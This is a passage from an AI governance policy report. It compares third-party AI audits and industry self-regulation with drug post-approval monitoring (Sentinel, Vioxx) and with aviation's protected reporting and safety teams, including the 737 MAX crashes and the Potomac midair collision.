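Developers will choose and pay most of the auditors that the accord requires them to hire by 31 December. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that dislikes one auditor can look for another. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem with criteria that rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially.

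METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it accepts free use of the company's models. But it depends on companies for access, which could influence it as much as payment would, because it can't do its assessments unless companies invite it. So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. In May 2026 it found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic still gave METR access for the longer assessment three months later.

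A less cooperative company would be harder to assess. METR said of its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

Auditors also have no agreed standard to apply. An accountant can compare a company's books with published accounting rules, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that standards and methods for frontier AI were still at an early stage. Outside checks mostly covered narrow technical matters, such as whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders were checking whether a company followed its own safety framework.

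Audits can cover the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Testing the model is the most direct way to find danger, but the results go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways past the safeguards. A finding about who has the authority to stop a release stays true for longer. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, a schedule that would suit governance much better than models that developers replace every few months.

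An industry body could help with both problems by writing one standard and employing the inspectors itself. In Thomas's design, full-time inspectors report to the body's board, and the staff who write the tests are separate from those who enforce the rules. A levy on companies that supply computing power funds the body, so no single developer can threaten its budget. This would reduce developers' influence, though less than it seems to, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and also supply much of the computing power.

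### Competition law and low standards

Competition law limits what rivals can agree among themselves. If six developers agreed to hold back a dangerous kind of model for three months, a court might conclude that they were restricting supply to protect their profits. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has already accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Even for its modest information-sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with members' lawyers what they could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

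Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. The exception would need to be narrow, because large companies could use an expensive testing rule to keep small ones out. He would let the government supervisor decide which developers must join, because existing members would set the threshold in their own favor. The requirement would start with developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations.

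They might also set undemanding rules. Thomas concedes that, without pressure, the body's best strategy would be to satisfy the statute once "and then stop". He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new one would need majority support from both groups. That would keep out obvious friends of the industry, but it would also let the companies block anyone they found too strict.

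Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that Congress should not copy FINRA because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Thomas tries to meet one constitutional challenge, the doctrine that a private body can't make binding law on its own, by requiring the supervisor to approve every rule. This protects the scheme legally but gives up some of the speed that made it attractive.

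Most of these remedies need a statute, and Congress is at an impasse on AI. Thomas suggests the president could begin with a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which can shield agreements between companies from competition law. Federal agencies could then buy only from developers that followed government-approved standards. A developer that earned little from federal contracts could still refuse to join.

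## Does monitoring after approval find what earlier tests missed? Medicines

Before selling a new drug, a company must run clinical trials, in which researchers usually give the drug to some patients and a placebo or an older treatment to others. Most of the main trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

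Trials of that size often miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people will probably produce no cases, and by the 3/n rule, finding none only excludes rates above about one in 330. A six-month trial also can't reveal a side effect that takes 18 months to appear. Extra heart attacks among elderly patients are hard to notice because doctors expect some anyway, so only a comparison with similar people who didn't take the drug will show the excess.

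### Reports, follow-up studies and the power to act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects. Doctors and patients send them voluntarily, while manufacturers must by law pass on what they learn. In March 2026 the agency launched a single system to replace several older databases, as Practical Neurology's *FDA Launches New Adverse Event Monitoring System to Replace Legacy Systems* (2026) reported. It holds more than 32 million reports, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*. Safety staff look for problems reported unusually often with a particular drug. But a report shows only that someone suspected a link, and the database doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble.

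Manufacturers also file periodic safety reports, quarterly in a drug's first years on the US market and annually after that, according to *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*. If a question remains, the FDA can order a new study or the company can agree in writing to do one. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* calls ordered studies "requirements" and agreed ones "commitments". About 90% of post-approval studies between 1990 and 2004 were commitments, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

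Before 2007, FDA officials who wanted a new warning on a drug's label, the official information for doctors, had to ask the manufacturer to add it. The FDA later wrote that these negotiations were "often protracted", and it had few ways to end them. In 2007 Congress passed a law that let the agency require the change, as the FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) explains. The law also let the agency impose risk-management programmes, which can, for example, restrict who may prescribe a drug. In rare cases the FDA removes a drug from the market.

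The European Union gives much of this work to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Each member state appoints a member, and the European Commission appoints six independent scientists, along with representatives of patients and health professionals, according to EMA's *PRAC members*. The committee meets every month and publishes its agendas and minutes, according to EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)*. It reviews possible side effects, manufacturers' periodic reports and their plans for managing risks. A member state or the Commission can ask for a full review of a drug. The committee began 21 such reviews in roughly its first year, according to CPHI Online's *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee*. It makes recommendations, and the Commission or national authorities make the binding decisions.

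PRAC is a standing body, but drug makers have no seats on it, whereas AI developers sit on the EU's Signatory Taskforce. Europe's drug regulators evidently can get information from manufacturers without making them members, because the law already requires manufacturers to supply it.

### How Sentinel works

The FDA can check a suspicion against medical records through Sentinel, a network that the 2007 law required it to build. If officials suspect that a new diabetes drug inflames the pancreas, for example, Sentinel's operations centre writes a program that counts cases among people who took the drug and among similar people who took an older one. The centre sends the program to insurers and health systems, which have already converted their records to a common format. They run it on their own computers and return results without patients' identities. The FDA never holds the underlying records,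 according to its *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*.

Sentinel covered at least 100 million people when it began full operation in 2016. Unlike voluntary reports, its data include the number of people who took a drug and a group to compare them with. From 2016 to 2024, however, the FDA judged Sentinel's standard tools insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns, mainly because insurance claims contain too little clinical detail. A claim may show that a patient had a scan but not what the doctor saw on it. The FDA has responded by adding a network that links claims to fuller medical records for more than 25 million people.

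In December 2025, FDA officials told drug makers that they had completed 784 Sentinel analyses since 2016, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). The analyses contributed to 12 label changes, four public safety warnings and one withdrawal. That is a low yield if the purpose is to find new dangers, but many analyses were useful because they gave reassurance. Officials had mostly used Sentinel to answer questions that people had already raised, and had searched for unsuspected side effects in only eight products.

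Companies can use part of the network through Innovation in Medical Evidence and Development Surveillance (IMEDS), a public-private programme. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA, has run it since 2013 to open Sentinel's tools to outsiders, according to its *IMEDS Webinar Transcript* (2024). Citeline's *Reagan-Udall, Pfizer Testing Ways To Tap Sentinel Network Without FDA* reported that Pfizer funded an early pilot. Ten of Sentinel's data partners take part. When a company brings a question, staff check whether it concerns a safety issue of public interest and can be answered from the data. The company receives an answer but not the patients' records.

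IMEDS and the follow-up studies that companies agree to do are joint work between drug makers and the public side. By contrast, companies must report to the FDA, carry out required studies and make ordered label changes. Sentinel falls in between. Manufacturers help pay for it through fees to the FDA and renegotiate the funding every five years, but officials choose the questions. At the December meeting, industry representatives asked about their own access to the data and said they expected Sentinel to replace more of the studies that the FDA requires of them.

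### How often danger appears after approval

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 drugs had at least one such event.

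Two newer studies addressed similar questions. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to drugs approved up to 2019. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covered cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on preliminary evidence of benefit.

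| Study | Drugs | Share with a later safety action | Median time to first action | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | 32.0% | 4.2 years | Withdrawals, new boxed warnings, safety communications |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560, approved 2001–2019 | 23.2% | For actions within five years: 3.1 years before the 2007 law took effect, 1.8 years after | The same |
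| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | 69.2% | 2.2 years | The same, plus ordinary new warnings |

The cancer figure is high mainly because it includes ordinary warnings. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and manufacturers withdrew two for safety reasons.

Downing and colleagues counted 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Approval trials therefore missed something important about nearly a third of the drugs, but only about 1% proved dangerous enough to be withdrawn. Supporters of review before release can reasonably cite the 1% figure. Monitoring mostly changed how doctors used drugs that remained on sale.

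These studies count the FDA's actions, which are an imperfect measure of danger. A harmful drug that nobody investigated counts as safe, and some new warnings concern risks that reviewers already suspected at approval. Doernberg and colleagues found that the FDA first acted within five years on 20.7% of drugs approved before the 2007 law took effect and 14.4% of those approved after. The newer drugs may have been safer, the FDA may have found or acted on fewer problems, or the difference may be due to chance.

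Some evidence suggests that studying drugs more closely after approval helps find safety problems. Among 260 more recent drugs, those for which the FDA had required a follow-up study at approval reached their first safety action in about a third of the time the others took. Mooghali and colleagues found later actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required trials included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. But regulators probably ask for more study of the drugs that worry them most, so these comparisons exaggerate the effect of the studies.

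Hurried approval may also leave more safety problems to be found later. Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved close to its legal deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of others, and drugs with accelerated approval had them at 2.2 times the rate. Speed alone can't explain this, because drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events. Perhaps reviewers approved the easy cases quickly and needed until close to the deadline for the difficult ones.

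### What people knew about Vioxx, and when

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis. It caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. More than 80 million people took it between 1999 and 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

- November 1996: Merck scientists suggested in a memo that patients on Vioxx would have more heart problems than those on aspirin in a comparison trial, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported.
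- May 1999: The FDA approved Vioxx. Its deputy director for new drugs, Sandra Kweder, later told the Senate that the safety data covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, disagreed. In Graham (2004), *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, he described an earlier Merck study with nearly seven times the usual heart attack risk.
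- March 2000: Merck finished VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks affected 0.5% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen. The FDA received the results in June, according to Senator Charles Grassley (2004). Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart.
- February 2001: FDA advisers discussed the trial and called for more data.
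- June 2001: By now, Merck's placebo-controlled trials together showed a 35% higher risk of death or a serious clotting event. Joseph Ross and colleagues calculated this only in 2009, from data that emerged in lawsuits. Merck rejected their methods, and every member of the team had worked as a consultant for people suing the company, MDedge reported.
- April 2002: The FDA approved a label that described the heart risk. Negotiations with Merck had taken more than a year, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*.
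- August 2004: Graham presented a study of patient records from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer. High doses of Vioxx carried 3.7 times the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death that patients faced on Celebrex, a competing drug.
- September 2004: Merck stopped APPROVe, a trial of Vioxx against placebo, after 46 patients on the drug and 26 on placebo had serious clotting events. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

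VIGOR was a study after approval, so the system produced strong evidence of danger within about a year. Vioxx then stayed on the market for more than four years, mainly because VIGOR had no placebo group. The results alone couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and Merck favored the second explanation, which let sales continue. Secrecy doesn't explain most of the delay, because the FDA had the VIGOR results within months.

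Kweder defended the delay to the Senate, saying that studies of patient records had produced conflicting results and that smoking or high blood pressure could distort them. She thought long placebo-controlled trials would settle the matter, and one eventually did. Her statistical argument is sound, but millions of people kept taking the drug while the trial ran. Graham applied the risks in two Merck trials to everyone who took the drug and estimated that there were 88,000 to 139,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His estimate from the Kaiser study was nearly 28,000, so the true number is very uncertain.

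Graham also blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about it afterwards, while his own safety office could only try to persuade it. He testified that managers pressed him to soften his conclusions and that one of them called his study "a scientific rumor". Kweder said he had revised the conclusions voluntarily. Whoever was right, an office that has declared a product safe has an incentive to doubt evidence that it is unsafe.

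### Missing reports and unfinished studies

Reports from doctors contributed almost nothing to the discovery. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) compared the World Health Organization (WHO) database of side-effect reports with European health records covering about 30 million people. The European records contained 49 heart attacks among Vioxx users by the end of 2000, but the WHO database didn't receive its first report of one until late 2003.

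The reporting database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks on Vioxx. About 93% of them had happened before Merck withdrew the drug, but the reports arrived only after the publicity. At the rate in the VIGOR trial, a doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would probably have seen one heart attack or none over a period as long as the trial, and would have had little reason to blame a painkiller. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that reporting systems miss more than 90% of serious side effects. The Vioxx case suggests that the missing reports aren't random, since people tend to report side effects they have already heard about.

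Health records would have shown the danger much earlier. By the third quarter of 2000, the heart attack rate among Vioxx users in the European data was 4.5 times that of non-users. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found that British records showed a clear excess of heart attacks, strokes and heart failure within two years of the launch. They compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with their use in earlier months, which removes the effect of anything about the patient that stayed the same, such as sex or inherited risk. A more conventional comparison with other patients took three years to show the danger.

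Both teams knew which drug and which illness to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to pick that pair out of thousands of combinations. If it checked 1,000 harmless drugs against 100 illnesses each, a test that is wrong 5% of the time would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Patadia and colleagues also note that their method didn't correct for other differences between patients, and that real monitoring would have lagged by six months to a year while records became available.

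Follow-up studies can resolve such doubts, but they are slow. Graham's took nearly three years. In 2007 Congress, worried about old, unfinished studies, required the FDA to review the backlog every year, and the agency has now completed seventeen reviews. RAPS reported that the FDA has required an average of 299 new studies a year since 2018 and considers most of them on schedule. For 2024, RAPS gives an on-time rate of 70% for legal requirements and 80% for commitments, although these figures may refer to annual progress reports rather than the studies.

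### What AI monitoring would need

Even long and expensive drug trials regularly miss rare and slow harms, and in this important respect the record of medicines supports continuing oversight of AI. But evidence of those harms was of little use unless someone could act on it. Officials who relied entirely on Merck's interpretation would have had no independent way to test it. The Kaiser study gave them one, but its results came more than two years after the label change, which officials could get only by negotiating with Merck. This favours a regulator with legal powers over a group that only exchanges information, though such a group could help the regulator decide what to investigate.

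Sentinel's design could carry over to AI fairly well. AI companies hold the evidence about how their systems are used, but they won't want to hand over customers' conversations. Officials could send each company the same program to count a particular kind of failure in its logs, and collect only the totals. Someone would first have to define the failure precisely and put the logs in a common format, as was also necessary for medical records.

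Other parts of drug monitoring have no ready equivalent for AI. Researchers could combine five years of evidence about Vioxx because the drug stayed the same, whereas developers keep changing their models. Prescription records also show roughly how many people took a drug and for how long. Outsiders have no comparable count for AI models, least of all for open-weight ones, so they can't tell whether ten reported incidents came from a thousand risky uses or a billion.

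AI monitoring also lacks a comparison group. If criminals use a chatbot in a cyberattack on a company, it is hard to know whether they would have succeeded without it. For many AI failures, the developer also holds the only record, whereas in medicine a hospital with no stake in the drug usually records the heart attack.

One advantage of AI is that a developer can give an update to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two halves within days. It can also compare the same customer's results before and after the change, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues did with patients. These comparisons would work well for common faults such as bad medical advice or broken code, but would help little with a rare catastrophe or a criminal who hides what he is doing.

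A direct answer for AI would require a study like the one by Downing and colleagues. Researchers would take every frontier model from a given period and record what testers knew about it on release day. They would then count the serious faults found later, and note when and how each was found. They would need to know how many times people had used each version, and for what. They would also need reports from customers and outside investigators as well as developers, all rated on the same severity scale. Finally, they would have to check whether repeating the original tests would catch each fault, because otherwise they couldn't tell faults that only real use reveals from those that careless testers missed.

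The sample of models would be small. If testers had missed a serious fault in 13 of 40 models, the share would be close to the one for drugs, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 48%. The delay in finding faults would matter as much as the share. Officials would have time to act on faults that appeared within weeks, but those that took four years to find, like the typical drug problem, would mostly be in models that nobody used any more.

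## Does protected reporting make an industry safer? Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for sharing such warnings. The crash prompted the government to create one the following year, according to Flying's *ASRS*.

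A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes, whereas doctors had little reason to connect a heart attack with Vioxx. But a pilot who reports the mistake admits to breaking a rule, and the regulator can suspend her licence. Protected reporting is meant to remove that risk.

### NASA's reporting system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had good reason not to confide in the FAA, because it also punishes them. Within four months the FAA had handed the work to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence. NASA's version is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

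Anyone can send in a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents. NASA also sends both kinds to the FAA, and it leaves the names in.

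With any other report, NASA stamps the date on the strip that identifies the sender and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Staff then delete anything else that could identify the people involved and, according to NASA (2021), remove company names too. If the hazard is urgent, they immediately send the anonymous version to the FAA. The FAA has promised not to ask who sent a report, and says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

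The receipt is valuable because the FAA may learn of the same mistake from another source, such as radar. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
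- She sent the report within 10 days of the event, or of when she should have noticed it.

This is a narrow safe harbour. A pilot who has used it can't normally rely on it again for five years, and it never covers deliberate rule-breaking.

NASA's *CALLBACK* says the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. But NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify the reports and leaves any action to the authorities it alerts. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because a pilot may protect herself by reporting a mistake she could be punished for, but has much less reason to report a hazard that nobody would blame on her.

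### Employee programmes and flight recorders

Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can contact the pilot to clarify the report. Airlines' own programmes keep reports closer to the people who can fix the problem. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline's employees report to a committee with members from management, the union and the FAA. The committee looks for the cause and arranges a correction. Nobody can use an accepted report to discipline the employee. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

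In flight-data monitoring, airlines download data from their aircraft's recorders and search it for events such as steep approaches or collision warnings. The data shows what the aircraft did without depending on anyone's honesty, and a pilot's report may explain why it happened.

Much of this information is secret by law. Congress feared that companies would not share data the public might see, because it could be "incomplete, unreliable, and quite sensitive", according to FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022). It also reasoned that the public would lose nothing through secrecy, since companies weren't publishing the data anyway. This argument was reasonable when the programmes were new, but it is less convincing now that the government relies on the data to judge whether flying is safe.

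A shared database, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), combines the reports with recorder and radar data. MITRE, a non-profit, removes the airlines' names and lets each participant compare its record with the combined figures. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It can draw on radar data from over 120 million flights. Even the NTSB may request ASIAS data only for specific airline accidents, and it needs permission from the programme's board to receive or publish the data.

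### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chooses fixes

*Commercial Aviation Safety Team* (Bozin) reports that an airline association, Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association formed a team in January 1997 to coordinate their safety work. A month later, according to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007), a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA invited the industry team into a joint programme in 1998, and the resulting group became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

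Earlier efforts had disappointed partly because government and companies worked separately, according to *Aviation Safety* (2000), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The new group started from the accident record and chose six problems that had caused 79% of fatal US commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997, including pilots losing control and crashes during landing.

For each problem, one team of government and industry experts reconstructs selected accidents step by step and ranks possible fixes by how well each would have prevented those accidents. A second team considers each fix's cost, time, technology, day-to-day practicality and politics, and whether it needs a new rule. Before giving final approval, the steering committee, which the FAA and industry chair together, seeks commitments from everyone who would have to act.

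The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) acknowledges that companies still have "wide discretion" over whether to adopt a fix. But refusing one would be awkward for an airline whose own representative had helped to choose it.

The need for agreement can also weaken the fixes. GAO found that a parallel group for private and small aircraft gave heavy weight to low cost and to avoiding new regulations, and favoured measures such as extra training. The group also chose a much easier goal, equivalent to cutting fatal accidents by about 20%.

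Fatal airline accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a fix has worked, so CAST needs to track the events that usually precede them, which ASIAS helps it do. For example, if airlines adopt a new approach to a mountain airport and their crews then receive fewer terrain warnings, the change is probably helping.

CAST now works under the US Aviation Safety Team, which grew out of the ASIAS board. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to keep the new team's information from the public indefinitely, including which companies have adopted which fixes. The agency could still publish summaries without names. Companies might report more under this rule, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell which of them had ignored the team's advice.

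### Terrain warnings, from crash reports to cockpits

When GAO wrote, the leading cause of fatal accidents to large airliners worldwide was controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, often in cloud or darkness. Older warning devices measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. Newer ones compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain.

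The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, led an international task force on these crashes from 1993, whose experts examined more than 250 accidents and incidents. CAST's team then reconstructed 10 accidents in detail and reached similar conclusions. The team recommended the newer device for both new and existing aircraft. Airlines had already fitted about 4,000 aircraft with it by the end of 1999, and the FAA made it compulsory in March 2000. The team published its final report that June.

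The device was a great success. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that, by early 2009, no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever had such an accident. That record ended in April 2010, when a Polish government aircraft flew into the ground near Smolensk, Russia, after its crew kept descending despite repeated terrain warnings.

CAST's share of the credit is harder to judge. The research began before CAST existed, airlines started installing the device before the team had finished its work, and the FAA's rule covered any airline that would not have installed it voluntarily. The group probably helped mainly by getting everyone to agree on one device, which made the rule easier to pass and sped up installation.

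### What the 83% figure shows

The fatality risk of US commercial flying fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. This beat the commission's 80% goal, but that goal was for fatal accidents per flight. CAST's fatality risk weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half an accident. Several accidents that each killed one person would therefore raise the commission's measure much more than CAST's.

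Flying was already becoming safer worldwide. A passenger's risk of death has roughly halved every decade for five decades, according to *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024). AeroSafety World reported that it fell from one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, a drop of about 52%. If the US had only followed that trend, its risk would have halved. For the US risk to fall by 83%, the remaining half had to fall by about another two-thirds.

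The 83% fall looks more impressive against the American record before 1998, because it did not continue an existing trend. GAO found that the fatal accident rate of large US airlines fell from 26 per million departures in 1959 to one or fewer after jets arrived in the 1960s, then stayed about level for three decades.

Chance could explain part of the improvement, because the numbers are so small. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years, with a total risk equal to 13.9 crashes with no survivors. That is about 0.6 a year, so one such crash adds as much risk as 20 average months, and the result depends heavily on which years one compares. The planners also used 1994 to 1996 as the baseline for their goal, and 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, so some improvement was likely whatever anyone did.

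New technology accounts for another part of the improvement. The FAA also credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", as does an FAA paper published by NHTSA (2016), the road safety agency. Countries without CAST are not a good control group, because their airlines bought the same aircraft and often the same warning devices.

In 2000, GAO found that only one of the five teams with fixes under way had a measure that could show whether its fixes worked. That team, which dealt with engines that break apart in flight, planned to count the cracks that inspectors found and the serious engine failures that still occurred. Both were so rare that the team would need two to five years to judge the result.

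CAST probably made flying safer, since it directed money towards the causes of most fatal accidents and got competing organisations to act together. But the 83% figure does not measure its effect. The figure is even weaker evidence for protected reporting, because CAST based its early fixes mainly on accident investigations. Confidential reports became important to its work later, when there were few fatal accidents left to study.

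### Boeing's 737 MAX

Pilots' reports and flight recorders cover aircraft already in service. For a new design, the FAA depends on information from the manufacturer, and Congress allows it to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the company pays them.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings caused the software to do this repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

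In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator test and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. Boeing also persuaded FAA officials, who did not know the company had made the software more powerful, to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

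Protected reporting produced one relevant warning. In November 2018, after the first crash, an American captain complained through ASRS that the manual did not explain the aircraft's systems properly. The FAA's analysts had stronger evidence, estimating in December that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came three months later.

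A Boeing engineer could have sent a report to NASA's ASRS, but ASRS offers relief from FAA penalties, and an engineer probably had more to fear from his manager. Delegation made this worse because the people best placed to warn the regulator worked for the company they would have been reporting.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died, making it the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). CAST had aimed to halve the fatality risk again between 2010 and 2025.

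Radar had recorded the danger for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Most of the encounters were not near misses in the ordinary sense, because the pilots may have seen each other and kept clear, but they showed how often safety depended on pilots spotting other aircraft by eye.

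People reported very few of these encounters, as the NTSB found when it compared the systems:

| Source | Period | Close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, within one nautical mile and 400 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
| Radar, within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Airline pilots' reports to their employers' programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 a month |
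| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 2.1 a year |
| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 0.9 a year |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None |

The gap shows that even well-protected reporting can miss most of a hazard. Pilots may not have hidden anything, since they can't report a helicopter they never saw and have little reason to report one they easily avoided.

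Flight-data monitoring had a gap in the same place. An airliner's collision-avoidance system doesn't order the crew to climb or descend when the aircraft is below about 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms. It still gives a milder warning there, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save those warnings for monitoring. Crews received 13.9 orders to climb or descend per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally, so one of the country's most dangerous pieces of airspace looked safer than average by that measure.

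The FAA also had software that flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of the encounters as a near midair collision.

In response to a near miss in 2013, the tower's controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the helicopter route beside the airport. At one point on the route, a helicopter flying at the 200-foot height limit could pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. In a later sample of 523 helicopter flights along that stretch, about half exceeded the limit at least once.

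Members of the group recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not acted on the proposal. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on helicopter charts, but the FAA refused because it defines "hotspots" as areas on the ground. The FAA removed that section of the route in March 2025, six weeks after the collision and about twelve years after the near miss.

The working group was effectively a small standing group. Its knowledgeable members found the hazard and proposed a sensible fix, but they had no formal status and no authority over the chart. The senior managers who blocked their ideas worked for the FAA, which both runs and regulates air traffic control. Like the FDA office that had approved Vioxx, the FAA was judging its own earlier decisions.

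Other organisations lacked the information to press for a change. The airline took part in ASIAS but had no access to the radar counts, and the Army did not take part at all. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the FAA required airlines to tell outside organisations about hazards, but its guidance for its own air traffic division did not require the same.

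Controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable using the protected reporting system. But some staff in the air traffic division feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to the NTSB until she had retired. The promise not to punish people for filing reports apparently did little to protect those who argued with their managers in person.

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations. One calls for a standard definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters, which would let outsiders spot the next dangerous route. In January 2026 the FAA announced a single office to manage safety across the agency, a job previously split among five divisions. Whether that office can overrule air traffic managers will matter more than how much data it holds.

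### What made reporting useful

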